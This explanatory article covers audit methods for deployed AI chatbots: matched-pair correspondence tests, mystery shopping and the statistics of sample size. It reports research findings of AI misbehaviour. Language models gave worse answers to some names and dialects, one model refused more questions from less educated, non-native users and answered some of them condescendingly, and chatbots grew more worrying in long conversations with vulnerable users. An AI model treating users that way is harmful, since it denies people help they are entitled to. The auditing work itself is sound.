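# Covert Audits of Deployed AI Systems: Correspondence Tests, Mystery Shoppers and Their Limits

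## What are correspondence audits and mystery shopping?

A correspondence audit is an experiment that sends written inquiries or applications that differ only in one signalled trait, then compares the replies. Mystery shopping is the broader practice of posing as an ordinary customer to record how a service behaves. Civil rights groups, economists and regulators developed these methods to check on landlords, employers, bank staff and others. Auditors can also use them on chatbots, automated leasing agents and hiring software, without help from the company that built the system.

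Two hypothetical renters write to the same landlord about the same apartment. Both earn $5,000 a month, want to move in on March 1, and ask for a viewing. One signs as Greg Baker and the other as Jamal Jones, a name that most Americans read as Black. The landlord offers Greg an appointment but doesn't reply to Jamal.

This pair alone proves very little. The landlord may have overlooked an e-mail, let the apartment between the two messages, or preferred the wording of Greg's message (the wordings have to differ a little, or the landlord would notice). So the tester repeats the test with several hundred landlords, choosing at random each time which name goes on which message and which message goes first. Apart from chance differences, the Greg and Jamal messages then have the same mix of wordings, arrival times and landlords who overlook e-mails. If 60 percent of the Greg messages get a reply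 and 50 percent of the Jamal messages do, the ten-point difference estimates the effect of the name.

Let Y(G) be 1 if a landlord would answer a given message under Greg's name and 0 otherwise, and let Y(J) be the same for Jamal's. The tester wants to know the average of Y(G) − Y(J). Nobody can observe both values for the same message at the same moment. But because the tester chose the name by coin flip, the difference between the two observed reply rates is an unbiased estimate of that average. The name is the *signal*, the cue that conveys the trait, and the two messages form a *matched pair*.

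Complaints cannot replace audits, because they depend on the customer knowing that something went wrong. In *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, a national study for the US housing department, Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013) describe an agent who showed a white visitor two apartments and handed over application forms for both. Two hours later, an equally qualified Hispanic visitor at the same office was told that nothing was available. A real renter would probably have believed it. Asking the agent would not have helped much either, since people tend to give the respectable answer in surveys and interviews. For this reason, Gaddis (2017) recommends audits for such questions in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*.

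Outcome statistics have a different weakness, which is that they do not isolate the cause of a gap between groups. White and minority households in the United States live in very different housing, but they also differ in income, assets and debts, so the housing gap does not show how much agents' behaviour today contributes to it. The same problem arises with software. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, score 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants when only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 was enough. Neither result could show whether the model was biased or the groups of applicants really differed, so the researchers ran a correspondence experiment to find out.

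### From Manhattan brokers to the Fortune 500

The earliest housing audits that Oh and Yinger found for *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (2015) took place in Manhattan in 1953 and 1954. A Black tester or couple asked a broker for a certain type of apartment, and a white tester then made the same request at the same office. The organisers visited 27 firms and found discrimination at 22. In 1966 the Chicago Freedom Movement, which Martin Luther King Jr. had joined, collected enough test evidence for 74 complaints against 16 brokers. The US Department of Justice did not set up its own testing programme until 1991. Evidence from that programme has since helped to resolve 111 cases, according to the department's *Fair Housing Testing Program*.

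In a *paired test*, two trained people with matched profiles approach the same provider in person, by phone or online. In a typical housing study, researchers draw a random sample of advertised homes and assign both testers incomes that qualify them for the home. The testers go separately, usually in random order, and each records on a form what the agent offered and showed. The US housing department has sponsored four such national studies, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The last included 8,047 tests in 28 metropolitan areas.

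The national studies also had to decide how to measure discrimination. In 30 percent of the 1977 rental tests, agents told only the white tester that the advertised home was available. Some of those cases were accidents, such as when an apartment was rented between the two visits. Researchers therefore subtract the share of tests in which only the Black tester was told the home was available, about 11 percent, which leaves a *net measure* of 19 percent. By 2012 each share was about 5 percent and the net measure was zero, though the comparison is rough because the protocols had changed. Discrimination had not vanished, however. Turner and colleagues found that Black renters in 2012 were still told of 11.4 percent fewer available homes than their white partners, and Black buyers of 17 percent fewer.

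In-person testing is expensive, and researchers cannot randomly assign race to testers. Two people matched on age, height, dress and manner still differ in ways that an agent may notice but a researcher may miss. Testers also usually know the purpose of the study and may act on what they expect to find. Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Yinger has long argued that unmatched traits are unlikely to be an important source of bias in housing, where agents ask customers few questions. In the 2000 study, the results barely changed when researchers accounted for testers' real incomes and education. The concern seems better founded for job interviews, where personality matters more.

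Letters avoid that problem because a tester can put any name on any letter. British researchers Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke published what appears to be the first correspondence audit in 1970, on racial discrimination in employment. In the best-known audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each quality level, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

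Résumés with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, or about one for every 10 applications, while those with Black-sounding names drew them 6.45 percent of the time, or about one for every 15. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience, by the study's estimate. Better credentials did not close the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent under a white-sounding name, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent under a Black-sounding one, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

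Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their study measured callbacks, not jobs or wages, and that names only suggest race, so some employers may not have noticed the signal. Also, for 83 percent of the advertisements, none of the fictitious applicants got a call, so the data showed nothing about how most individual employers treat Black and white candidates. The study could therefore describe a labour market but not identify which firms discriminated.

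For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters picked 108 large companies and sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, all in different counties. They aimed to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one Black name and one white name per pair. After the first wave, software they had written submitted most of the applications. They sent 83,643 applications in total. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names.

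The average gap of 2.1 points is smaller than the one from 2004, but the gap varied a great deal between companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Using a statistical rule that tolerates about one false accusation in twenty, the study identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. The gaps varied little between the outside vendors whose software runs the companies' hiring websites, so screening algorithms were probably not the cause.

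This is the more useful precedent of the two for testing an AI service, because such a test also concerns the conduct of one organisation. Kline and colleagues think evidence like theirs could help build a legal case or direct an investigator to the right firm, but doubt that it would always win a lawsuit alone. A firm that shows no discrimination in the audit may still discriminate at the interview, which the audit doesn't cover.

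### Mystery shopping and red-teaming

Commercial mystery shopping began as a way to check whether staff do what head office says they do. The *Mystery Shopping Research Guidelines* (2013) from Britain's Market Research Society (MRS) define it as the use of trained individuals who act as potential customers, experience a service and report on it in detail. Financial regulators now use it too. The European Banking Authority (EBA) describes it as undercover research into the quality of service and the conduct of financial institutions towards consumers.

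Most mystery shopping is a *single-arm test*, which records how one kind of customer is treated, with no matched comparison. This suits questions with a fixed standard, such as whether an adviser mentioned a fee or whether a chatbot offered a crisis line to a user who wrote about suicide. One visit can establish that a failure happened, and many visits can provide an estimate of how often it happens. But if a bank's adviser is curt with a shopper who has a foreign accent, a single-arm test can't show whether the adviser is curt with everybody. CGAP, a partnership that works on financial services for poor people, notes that mystery shopping can gather "anecdotal evidence" on how treatment varies with the customer's profile, but firmer evidence requires a matched shopper for comparison.

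A correspondence audit gives the cleanest comparison but covers a narrow range of behaviour, usually the first reply. Paired in-person testers can also record the rent an agent quotes, the neighbourhoods the agent recommends and the homes the agent shows them, but the testers are less closely matched.

Red-teaming is a different method, although AI companies often discuss it alongside audits. A red team attacks a system with trick questions, disguised requests or long manipulative conversations to find out whether it can be made to fail. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary customers encounter it, because they do not behave like attackers. A mystery shopper who starts to push a chatbot towards a bad answer is red-teaming and should report the result as such.

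### Auditing platforms

Audits still usually targeted people when Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed, in *Auditing Algorithms*, to use them on internet platforms. Their cautionary example was SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Agents tended to book the first flight on the screen, and the airline arranged the rankings so that the first flight was often its own, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president defended the practice before Congress as the reason for building the system. A single odd search result could have had many explanations, so it took repeated observation to see the pattern.

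Moving from landlords to platforms changes the target. The early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. An audit of a search engine with most of the market concerns one company, which has lawyers and a reason to resist. Sandvig and colleagues compared the work to investigative reporting, and they sorted the possible designs into five types:

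- In a *code audit*, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it, although code that depends on personal data may reveal little until somebody runs it on that data.
- In a *noninvasive user audit*, they ask users what a platform showed them or collect records of it, which disturbs nothing but makes causes hard to establish.
- In a *scraping audit*, a script sends a platform repeated queries and saves the results, without acting like a normal user.
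- In a *sock puppet audit*, programs impersonate users, often through false accounts, so that the researcher controls every trait the platform sees.
- In a *crowdsourced audit*, many paid or volunteer testers do the same job by hand.

The sock puppet design comes directly from the résumé study. The authors expected it to run into legal trouble in the United States, though, and saw more promise in crowdsourcing, including volunteers who would act as "secret shoppers". Most tests of AI services are either sock puppet audits, in which software types the messages, or crowdsourced audits, in which people do.

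### When an AI answers

Outside testers nearly always have *black-box access*, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model, its instructions or its data. They commonly use either the API or the consumer interface. The *API* is the programming interface through which developers send requests to a model, and it suits automated testing. The *consumer interface* is the website or app the public uses. It gives access to the *deployed system*, which is the whole product, including the model, hidden instructions, filters, tools, memory and account rules. Unlike a landlord, who is the same person by letter or by phone, a model reached through the API may behave differently from the product built on it. Gaebler and colleagues tested eight language models in a screening procedure of their own design, and as far as they knew the school district used no algorithm, so their results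 apply to those models in that procedure and not to any employer's actual system.

Volume is the most obvious gain. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran short of new job advertisements each week, and Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs so that employers would not grow suspicious. Gaebler and colleagues could rewrite each real application under eight identities, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and have a model score them all. The match is also tighter. A human employer who received the same résumé under eight names would spot the trick at once, whereas a model that starts each conversation afresh has no earlier copy to compare. (A product with memory across conversations takes some of this advantage away.)

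A chatbot also leaves a transcript. Housing testers write down what they remember of a visit, and two testers may remember a lukewarm welcome differently. With a transcript, the tester can remove the names and have someone judge the answers without knowing which customer received each one.

These gains come with a new source of noise. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same question can get a helpful answer and then, a minute later, a refusal. A difference between the answers to Greg and Jamal may therefore be due to chance. Auditors can account for this by asking each version of the question many times and comparing the rates of helpful answers, though deciding how many times to ask is a difficult statistical question.

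Services also change without notice, which auditors call *drift*. In *Auditing Algorithms*, a successor to the 2014 paper, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) listed the shifting nature of online content among the main obstacles to studying it. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, argue in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that handmade résumé pairs cannot keep up with matching software that companies repeatedly retrain. They have language models write the résumés instead. But a model that rewrites a résumé to signal a disability may also make the candidate sound less capable, a problem the older studies did not face. To reduce this risk, they produce a neutral résumé first and add the trait in a separate step, with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged.

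A company can change its chatbot's answers for every customer at once by editing the chatbot's instructions, whereas several hundred landlords do not all change their habits overnight. The results of a chatbot audit therefore apply only to the dates on its transcripts.

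## How is a matched pair built for a chatbot?

An auditor comparing how a chatbot treats two kinds of customer must choose a product to test, a task, a signal of which kind of customer is writing, and a wording. They must also decide how long each conversation should run, what counts as a worse answer, and how to hide from the scorers which customer got each answer. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) faced most of these choices when they audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They wanted to know whether Rufus works equally well for people who write in different varieties of English.

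### The target and the task

Amazon built Rufus on a custom model, so earlier tests of models such as GPT-4 revealed little about it. Harvey and colleagues typed every question by hand into Amazon's mobile app. This was slow, but it tested the whole deployed system, including the component that looks up products and customer reviews. They could also open a chat on a product's page and check the answer against that page.

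The testers opened a new Amazon account for the audit and cleared the chat history after each question so that it could not influence the next answer. Other designs need two *test accounts*, which a tester opens under fictitious identities. The accounts then have to match as closely as the messages do. If Greg's account has three years of purchases and Jamal's is a day old, any difference in the answers may come from the accounts' histories.

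The task should be something customers really ask for, and the right answer should be the same for both customers in the pair. Harvey and colleagues took their 30 questions from two Amazon announcements, one suggesting what shoppers could ask Rufus and one listing what shoppers had been asking. The questions ranged from what you need to make a soufflé to whether a jacket is machine washable. When a question concerned a specific product, the researchers picked a product at random from the first page of Amazon's search results. Amazon could hardly call these questions a trick, because it had published them itself. But a company has probably checked its chatbot on the questions it recommends, so errors may be more common on others.

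### Names, and what else they convey

An auditor can put a name in the message or in the account. The model certainly receives a name in the message, but few people introduce themselves to a shopping assistant, so a name in the account is more natural. Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) point out in *What's in a Name?* that companies have a reason to pass the account name to the model, which can use it to personalise replies. An outside tester can't see whether a company does this. If Greg's and Jamal's accounts get equally good answers, the model may treat both names equally, or it may never have received them.

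Haim and colleagues instead varied the name of a person the user asked about. Their 42 prompts asked GPT-4 and other models questions such as what to pay a named person for a bicycle or what salary to offer a named applicant. The models gave the most favourable numbers for names typical of white men and the least favourable for names typical of Black women. This measures how a model's answers depend on the person being asked about, rather than on the user.

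A name conveys more than race wherever it appears. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people in the United States which race they associated with various names. Some names differed mainly in the education of the mothers who choose them. In New York's birth records, about 92 percent of children named DaQuan have Black mothers, about the same share as for Jabari. But only 12.8 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of the Jabaris'.

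Respondents recognised the Black names most typical of less educated mothers as Black 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.5 percent for those most typical of educated mothers. So the names that signal race most reliably also tend to signal a poorer background. Last names also affect recognition. Respondents read Black first names as Black 82.5 percent of the time with a typically Black last name, but only 66.5 percent of the time with a typically white one. Gaddis notes that one hiring audit combined ordinary first names with Black last names and found no discrimination, possibly because employers missed the signal.

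Later surveys measured perceptions of class directly. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) drew on five surveys with 11,530 respondents, who on average thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. Even when respondents in one survey were told the person's degree, they placed Black names in a lower class than white ones, although the gap was much smaller for Ivy League degrees. *Signaling Class* (Gaddis, 2023) found that the social background of the parents who typically choose a name has little effect on the class people associate with white names, but a large effect for Black names. If a shopping assistant shows Jamal cheaper headphones than Greg, the difference may therefore reflect the income their names suggest as well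 as race.

Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names on the study's résumés. Butler and Homola also defend the practice in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, which combined an audit using many aliases with detailed public records to test whether something other than race was driving the responses. The two sides have measured different things, since surveys record what people think when asked about a name and audits record how they act. An employer may well have an impression of an applicant's class without acting on it.

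Neither kind of study shows what a language model infers from a name. An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by using many names from different social backgrounds, testing beforehand which race and class the model associates with them, and giving both customers the same stated income. The auditor also needs to check what age the model associates with each name. Johfre (2020) observes in *What Age Is in a Name?* that earlier studies tested names for race and class but did not ask how old people imagined the person to be.

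The choice of signal also affects what a result means legally. Haim and colleagues argue that a name audit doesn't directly demonstrate *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, since the auditor varied the name, not the race. They think a gap may instead point to *disparate impact*, which is harm to a protected group from a rule that doesn't mention the group. That depends on whether the company can justify the difference.

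### Dialect and false matches

Dialect is present in every message the chatbot receives, and the customer doesn't have to say anything about identity. It can also expose bias that direct questions about race do not. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* describes experiments by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues in which language models matched speakers of African American English with lower-prestige jobs and with words such as "dirty" and "lazy". Over time, the models had become less openly racist but more covertly so.

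Those experiments used pairs of tweets, an original in African American English and a version in Standard American English. Harvey and colleagues found that many of the pairs were not true matches. Crowdworkers had "translated" the tweets, with instructions to spell out acronyms, correct the punctuation and remove emoticons. They were supposed to keep swear words, apart from one racial slur, but often dropped them. In more than 10 percent of pairs, the original contained more swear words than its translation. Some workers also expanded contractions, which made the translations longer and stiffer.

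Language models tend to answer toxic text with toxic text, so a harsher response to the original tweet might be due to the swearing. These pairs therefore cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of tone, though the models may still have been biased by dialect. An auditor can catch such false matches by comparing the two sets of messages for length, formality, spelling and swearing before sending any.

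Harvey and colleagues consider questions written by speakers of each dialect ideal, but too expensive for many outside auditors. For their own audit, they instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites Standard American English according to rules from a linguists' atlas of English varieties. It turned each question into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and the researchers kept the standard version as the sixth variety.

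The researchers then made every version less formal in three steps, putting it in lower case, then removing the punctuation, then adding typos. Thirty questions in six varieties at four levels of formality made 720 prompts. Since each dialect went through the same steps, they could compare an African American English question full of typos with a standard one full of typos, which the tweet pairs had not allowed.

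The program can change a prompt too little or too much. Its atlas lists 76 features for Appalachian English but only 32 for Chicano English, and the program adds most of them only some of the time. As a result, many Chicano English prompts came out identical to the standard ones, while some Appalachian English prompts changed so much that the researchers discarded them and generated new ones.

Having a language model write the dialect is easier, but Harvey and colleagues advise against it because models exaggerate dialect features. AI-generated dialect can also cause an audit to miss a problem that real speakers run into. *DIA-HARM* (2026) tested 16 systems that detect harmful content and found that human-written dialect lowered their scores on F1, a standard accuracy measure, by 1.4 to 3.6 percent, while AI-generated dialect had no such effect.

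*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith et al., 2024) used text by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The language was genuine, but the speakers had written it for other purposes, so it didn't resemble a customer's request and its content differed between varieties. A good compromise would be to ask native speakers of each variety to put the same request in their own words.

### Voice, stated status and date of birth

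A voice conveys accent, but also sex, approximate age and the speaker's manner. *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties* shows how to hold the words constant. Ten men, two from each of five British varieties, recorded the same scripted answers to 15 interview questions, and the researchers ran the recordings through Google's speech-to-text service. With only two speakers per variety, it is hard to separate the effect of accent from individual habits such as talking fast. An auditor of a voice assistant should also save the assistant's transcript of what the customer said, if the product shows one, because a bad answer may mean that the assistant misheard the question or that it understood and still answered badly.

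Customers can also state a trait. MIT News reports an experiment in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all older models, sometimes gave less accurate answers to users who had less formal education, weaker English or a home outside the United States. According to Digital Watch's *MIT study finds AI chatbots underperform for vulnerable users*, Claude 3 Opus refused 11 percent of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 percent for control users, and 43.7 percent of refusals contained condescending language.

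Stating a trait signals it much more clearly than a name does, but people usually mention a trait because they think it matters to the answer. A customer who writes that she left school at 14 may want a simpler explanation, so a simpler answer is not necessarily a worse one. It helps if the other customer also gives a personal detail, such as having left school at 18. If one customer is both less educated and a non-native speaker, the auditor can't tell which trait caused a difference in the answers without also testing each one alone.

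A date of birth usually goes into the account, where it gives the customer's exact age without the customer having to mention it. It also shows whether the customer is legally a child. Comparing a 15-year-old with a 40-year-old may therefore test the product's rules for minors more than the model's own response to age, which is fine if the auditor wants to test those rules. Comparing a 30-year-old with a 70-year-old avoids that complication. As with account names, the tester may not know whether the date reaches the model.

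### When the conversations diverge

Harvey and colleagues scored a single answer to each question, but many services need several exchanges, and a pair is hard to keep matched across them. Suppose Greg and Jamal each ask a leasing chatbot for a viewing. It offers Greg a time but asks Jamal about his income. Their second messages can't sensibly be the same, so the conversations no longer match word for word after that.

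The test can still be fair if the auditor uses the same rule to choose each customer's next message based on the conversation so far. The signal is then the only systematic difference between Greg and Jamal, so any difference in how their conversations end, beyond chance, is an effect of the signal, including any effect that came through the chatbot's earlier replies. If human testers improvise, they may not apply the same rule to both customers, because a tester who expects Jamal to fail may give up sooner. Even with a common rule, the auditor cannot treat the fourth replies to Greg and Jamal as answers to the same question.

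The simplest rule is a fixed script: the customer sends the same messages whatever the chatbot replies. This keeps the inputs identical, but by the third message the customer may be ignoring a direct question from the chatbot. Fixed scripts work best for short conversations and for follow-ups that make sense after almost any reply, such as a question about fees.

With a branching script, the auditor writes a response to each reply the chatbot is likely to give. If it asks about income, the customer says $5,000 a month. If it refuses a viewing, the customer asks once more and then stops. The auditor needs a trial run to find the likely replies, and a stock response for any unexpected ones.

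A language model can also play the customer. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play people with mental-health problems in conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots. Each of the 30 characters combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky. Each character talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations. The chatbots' behaviour grew more worrying as the conversations went on, which a test of single replies would not have shown.

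The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims, and the chatbots behaved significantly better towards them. The healthy and vulnerable users wrote different messages throughout, so they were much less closely matched than a pair of résumés. The researchers also instructed the vulnerable users to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, which made the exercise closer to red-teaming than to mystery shopping. Pressure from these users may explain some of the worsening over time.

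A model told to play Jamal may also write in a style it associates with that name, and then the two messages no longer match. The two-step method that Yashwant and colleagues used for résumés works here too. The model writes a neutral message, and separate software adds the name or dialect.

### Which answer is worse?

Almost any two answers from a chatbot differ in some way, so an auditor should decide in advance which differences count. Harvey and colleagues looked for *quality-of-service harms*, which occur when a system works less well for some people than for others. They marked an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked some information, and as incorrect if it stated something false. They also marked an answer about a specific product as incorrect if it didn't point to relevant text on the product's page.

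These criteria suit a shopping assistant, but a tutoring chatbot may be right to withhold an answer so that the pupil works it out. Even for Rufus, uncertainty is the weaker measure, because asking what a garbled message means can be good service.

Haim and colleagues avoided such judgements by asking for numbers, such as a price, a salary or the probability of winning an election. Numbers can also reveal small gaps that a yes-or-no answer would miss, and the researchers suspect this is why an earlier résumé study of language models found no racial bias. However, this method doesn't measure differences in tone, such as whether the chatbot was condescending.

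Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in Standard American English. It also gave significantly more unsure answers to the Indian and Singaporean versions. Among prompts with typos, it still gave significantly more incorrect answers to the Singaporean versions than to the standard ones. The researchers asked each question only once because Rufus had given the same answer whenever they repeated one.

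Many of Rufus's errors came from a missing "is" in the question. When a question about a specific product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6 percent). When the question left it out, Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases (69 percent) and searched for other products instead of answering. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb, but speakers of Indian English generally do not, so the errors on the Indian prompts must have another cause. The finding gives Amazon a specific fault to fix, though the exact percentages could change with a different set of products because the 144 prompts were variants of only a few questions.

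The results are less reliable for some dialects than for others. Native speakers had checked Multi-VALUE's output for the other four dialects but not for Singaporean English, so some of the Singaporean errors may come from unnatural sentences. The lack of a significant gap for Chicano English is not very reassuring, because so many of those prompts were identical to the standard ones.

### Testing a copy of Rufus

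Typing prompts by hand limits the size of an audit, so Harvey and colleagues also ran automated tests on a copy of Rufus. They made the copy by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a set of instructions found online that somebody claimed to have extracted from Rufus, and sent it 1,620 prompts. The copy could not look up Amazon's products, so they measured only how often its answers were unsure. On identical prompts, the copy and the real Rufus matched more than 90 percent of the time on whether an answer was unsure. The copy also did worse with the non-standard dialects.

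An agreement rate of 90 percent can be uninformative when the behaviour is rare. Suppose each system were unsure about its own random 5 percent of prompts. They would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of the time without having anything in common. A more useful figure would be the share of prompts that confused the real Rufus and also confused the copy. The test also provides no evidence about incorrect answers, which do more harm.

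Harvey and colleagues recommend copying a chatbot only if the auditor knows the underlying model and its instructions. They knew neither for certain about Rufus and admit it was a poor candidate. Khanmigo, the tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, would be a better one, because the charity has named the tutor's underlying model. But Khanmigo uses a calculator for its calculations, so an auditor would have to ignore any arithmetic mistakes the copy made.

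### Hiding the customer from the scorer

Scorers who know which customer received an answer may see the treatment they expect. Removing names from the transcripts is not enough, because a question like "this here jacket machine washable?" also identifies the customer. Scorers should therefore see the same standard wording of the question in every case. The reply can also identify the customer if the chatbot greets Jamal by name or repeats a typo, so someone who isn't scoring should mask those parts. The auditor then shuffles the answers, has two people score each one separately, and reports how often they agree. To check that the masking worked, the auditor can ask the scorers afterwards to guess which customer received each answer.

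Harvey and colleagues scored the Rufus answers by hand and do not report blinding the scorers. This matters little when checking whether Rufus linked to the customer's orders, but more when judging whether an answer sounds unsure.

Some replies can't be judged without knowing the customer. Encouraging a bold business plan may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone in a manic episode. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore let their scorer, another language model, read both sides of the conversation. They compared its scores for individual replies with those of 27 clinicians. The correlation was 0.49 between the model and a clinician and 0.41 between two clinicians, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The model was thus about as reliable as a second clinician, but the clinicians didn't agree very well themselves. Replies to dialect speakers are also hard to judge. Fleisig and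 colleagues had native speakers rate them, since they are well placed to notice condescension, but *The Hrunting of AI* (2026), a study of how to improve language models' handling of English dialects, found low agreement between human raters.

A model that scores answers may share the bias the audit is meant to detect, so the auditor should hide the customers' identities from it as well whenever the same standard applies to both.

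## How many tests are needed to show unequal treatment?

An auditor may need about 270 matched pairs to detect a seven-percentage-point gap in how often two customers get what they ask for. Detecting a gap half that size takes about four times as many. These figures assume that the two customers in a pair usually get the same result, and they rise if the results often differ. With an AI service, the auditor must also decide whether to write new prompts or repeat the old ones.

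### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an auditor writes 200 different inquiries to a leasing chatbot and sends each one twice, once as Greg and once as Jamal. The chatbot offers a tour to both in 96 pairs, to neither in 70, only to Greg in 24, and only to Jamal in 10. Greg therefore gets 120 offers (60 percent) and Jamal gets 106 (53 percent). The *paired difference in rates*, the net measure from the housing studies, is (24 − 10)/200 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

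*McNemar's test* shows how easily chance could produce such an imbalance. If the name made no difference, each of the 34 disagreements would be equally likely to favour Greg or Jamal. With b disagreements in Greg's favour and c in Jamal's, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which here is 14²/34, or about 5.8. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, and a value of 5.8 or more about 1.6 percent of the time. The second percentage is the p-value, and because it is below 5 percent, most researchers would call the gap statistically significant.

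The test has several versions, and the choice between them matters when disagreements are few. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five of them across 9,595 scenarios in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. The "exact" version, which textbooks often recommend for small samples, was so cautious that it missed many real differences. They prefer the mid-p version, whose false alarm rate never exceeded the nominal 5 percent. For Greg and Jamal, the exact version gives a p-value of 2.4 percent and mid-p gives 1.7 percent, so the choice doesn't change the conclusion.

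An auditor who ignored the pairing and treated Greg's 200 results and Jamal's 200 results as unrelated samples would get a different p-value, about 16 percent, and might conclude that nothing was wrong. Some inquiries get a tour whoever sends them and others never do, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison.

Even so, 200 pairs is a little low. If the true gap is 7 points and 17 percent of pairs disagree, as in this example, a study of that size has about a two-in-three chance of reaching statistical significance. Researchers usually aim for four in five, which takes about 270 pairs. A gap of 3.5 points would take nearly 1,100 by the same formula. An auditor can estimate the share of disagreeing pairs from a short trial run and use it to choose the size of the full study.

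### New prompts or more repeats?

The calculation above treats the pairs as independent, which was reasonable because each of the 200 inquiries was different. If the auditor instead writes only 50 inquiries and sends each one four times under each name, there are still 200 pairs, but the four results for one inquiry resemble each other because they share its wording and subject. The pairs are then not independent, so McNemar's test no longer applies directly.

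Two kinds of variation now affect the result. The chatbot may favour Greg strongly when the inquiry mentions a housing voucher and not at all when it mentions a dog. Let B be the variance of the true gap from one prompt to another, where the true gap for a prompt is the one the auditor would find by repeating it endlessly. The chatbot may also answer the same message differently each time. Let W be the variance that this randomness adds to a single Greg-minus-Jamal comparison. With m prompts and k repeats of each, the variance of the estimated average gap is

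B/m + W/(mk)

The standard error, which is the square root of this, measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth. Doubling the number of prompts shrinks both terms, but doubling the repeats shrinks only the second. Fifty prompts about dogs will not reveal how the chatbot handles vouchers, however often the auditor sends them. With B = 0.04 and W = 0.20, the designs compare as follows:

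| Prompts (m) | Repeats (k) | Matched pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.042 |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.035 |

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the design with 50 prompts and four repeats measures the gap to within about 8 points, and the design with 100 prompts to within about 6. Repeating the original 50 prompts more times would never bring the standard error below 0.028. For the same number of conversations, using 200 prompts once each gives a more precise estimate than using 50 prompts four times each.

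Repeats are still useful because the auditor needs some to estimate W, and because a good new prompt may cost more than another conversation. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive the best number of repeats as the square root of (W/B) × (cost of a new prompt/cost of a repeat). If writing and checking a new inquiry costs as much as ten pairs of conversations, the figures above give about seven repeats.

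How much repetition helps in practice is less settled. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found that, for the median model, unlimited repeats could narrow the confidence interval by only 14 percent. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems, so there was little randomness to average away. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found repeats more useful. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison could detect was about 11 points. Pairing results by question reduced that to 8, and averaging over repeats as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

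The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues measured one model's score at a time, so B included all the variation in how hard the problems were. Wang measured differences between models, so difficulty shared by both models largely cancelled out. An audit with matched pairs resembles Wang's case. Because Greg and Jamal face the same model, their results may track each other from prompt to prompt even more closely than those of Wang's two models, which would make B small and repeats worthwhile.

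W also depends on the service and on what the auditor measures. Repeats would have been useless for Rufus because its answers did not vary. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' health questions to OpenAI's models three times each. When GPT-5.4 could search the web, two answers to the same question shared only about 17 or 18 percent of their cited webpages. The medical concepts the model added overlapped by about 62 percent. An audit of the sources a chatbot recommends would therefore need more repeats than an audit of its medical advice.

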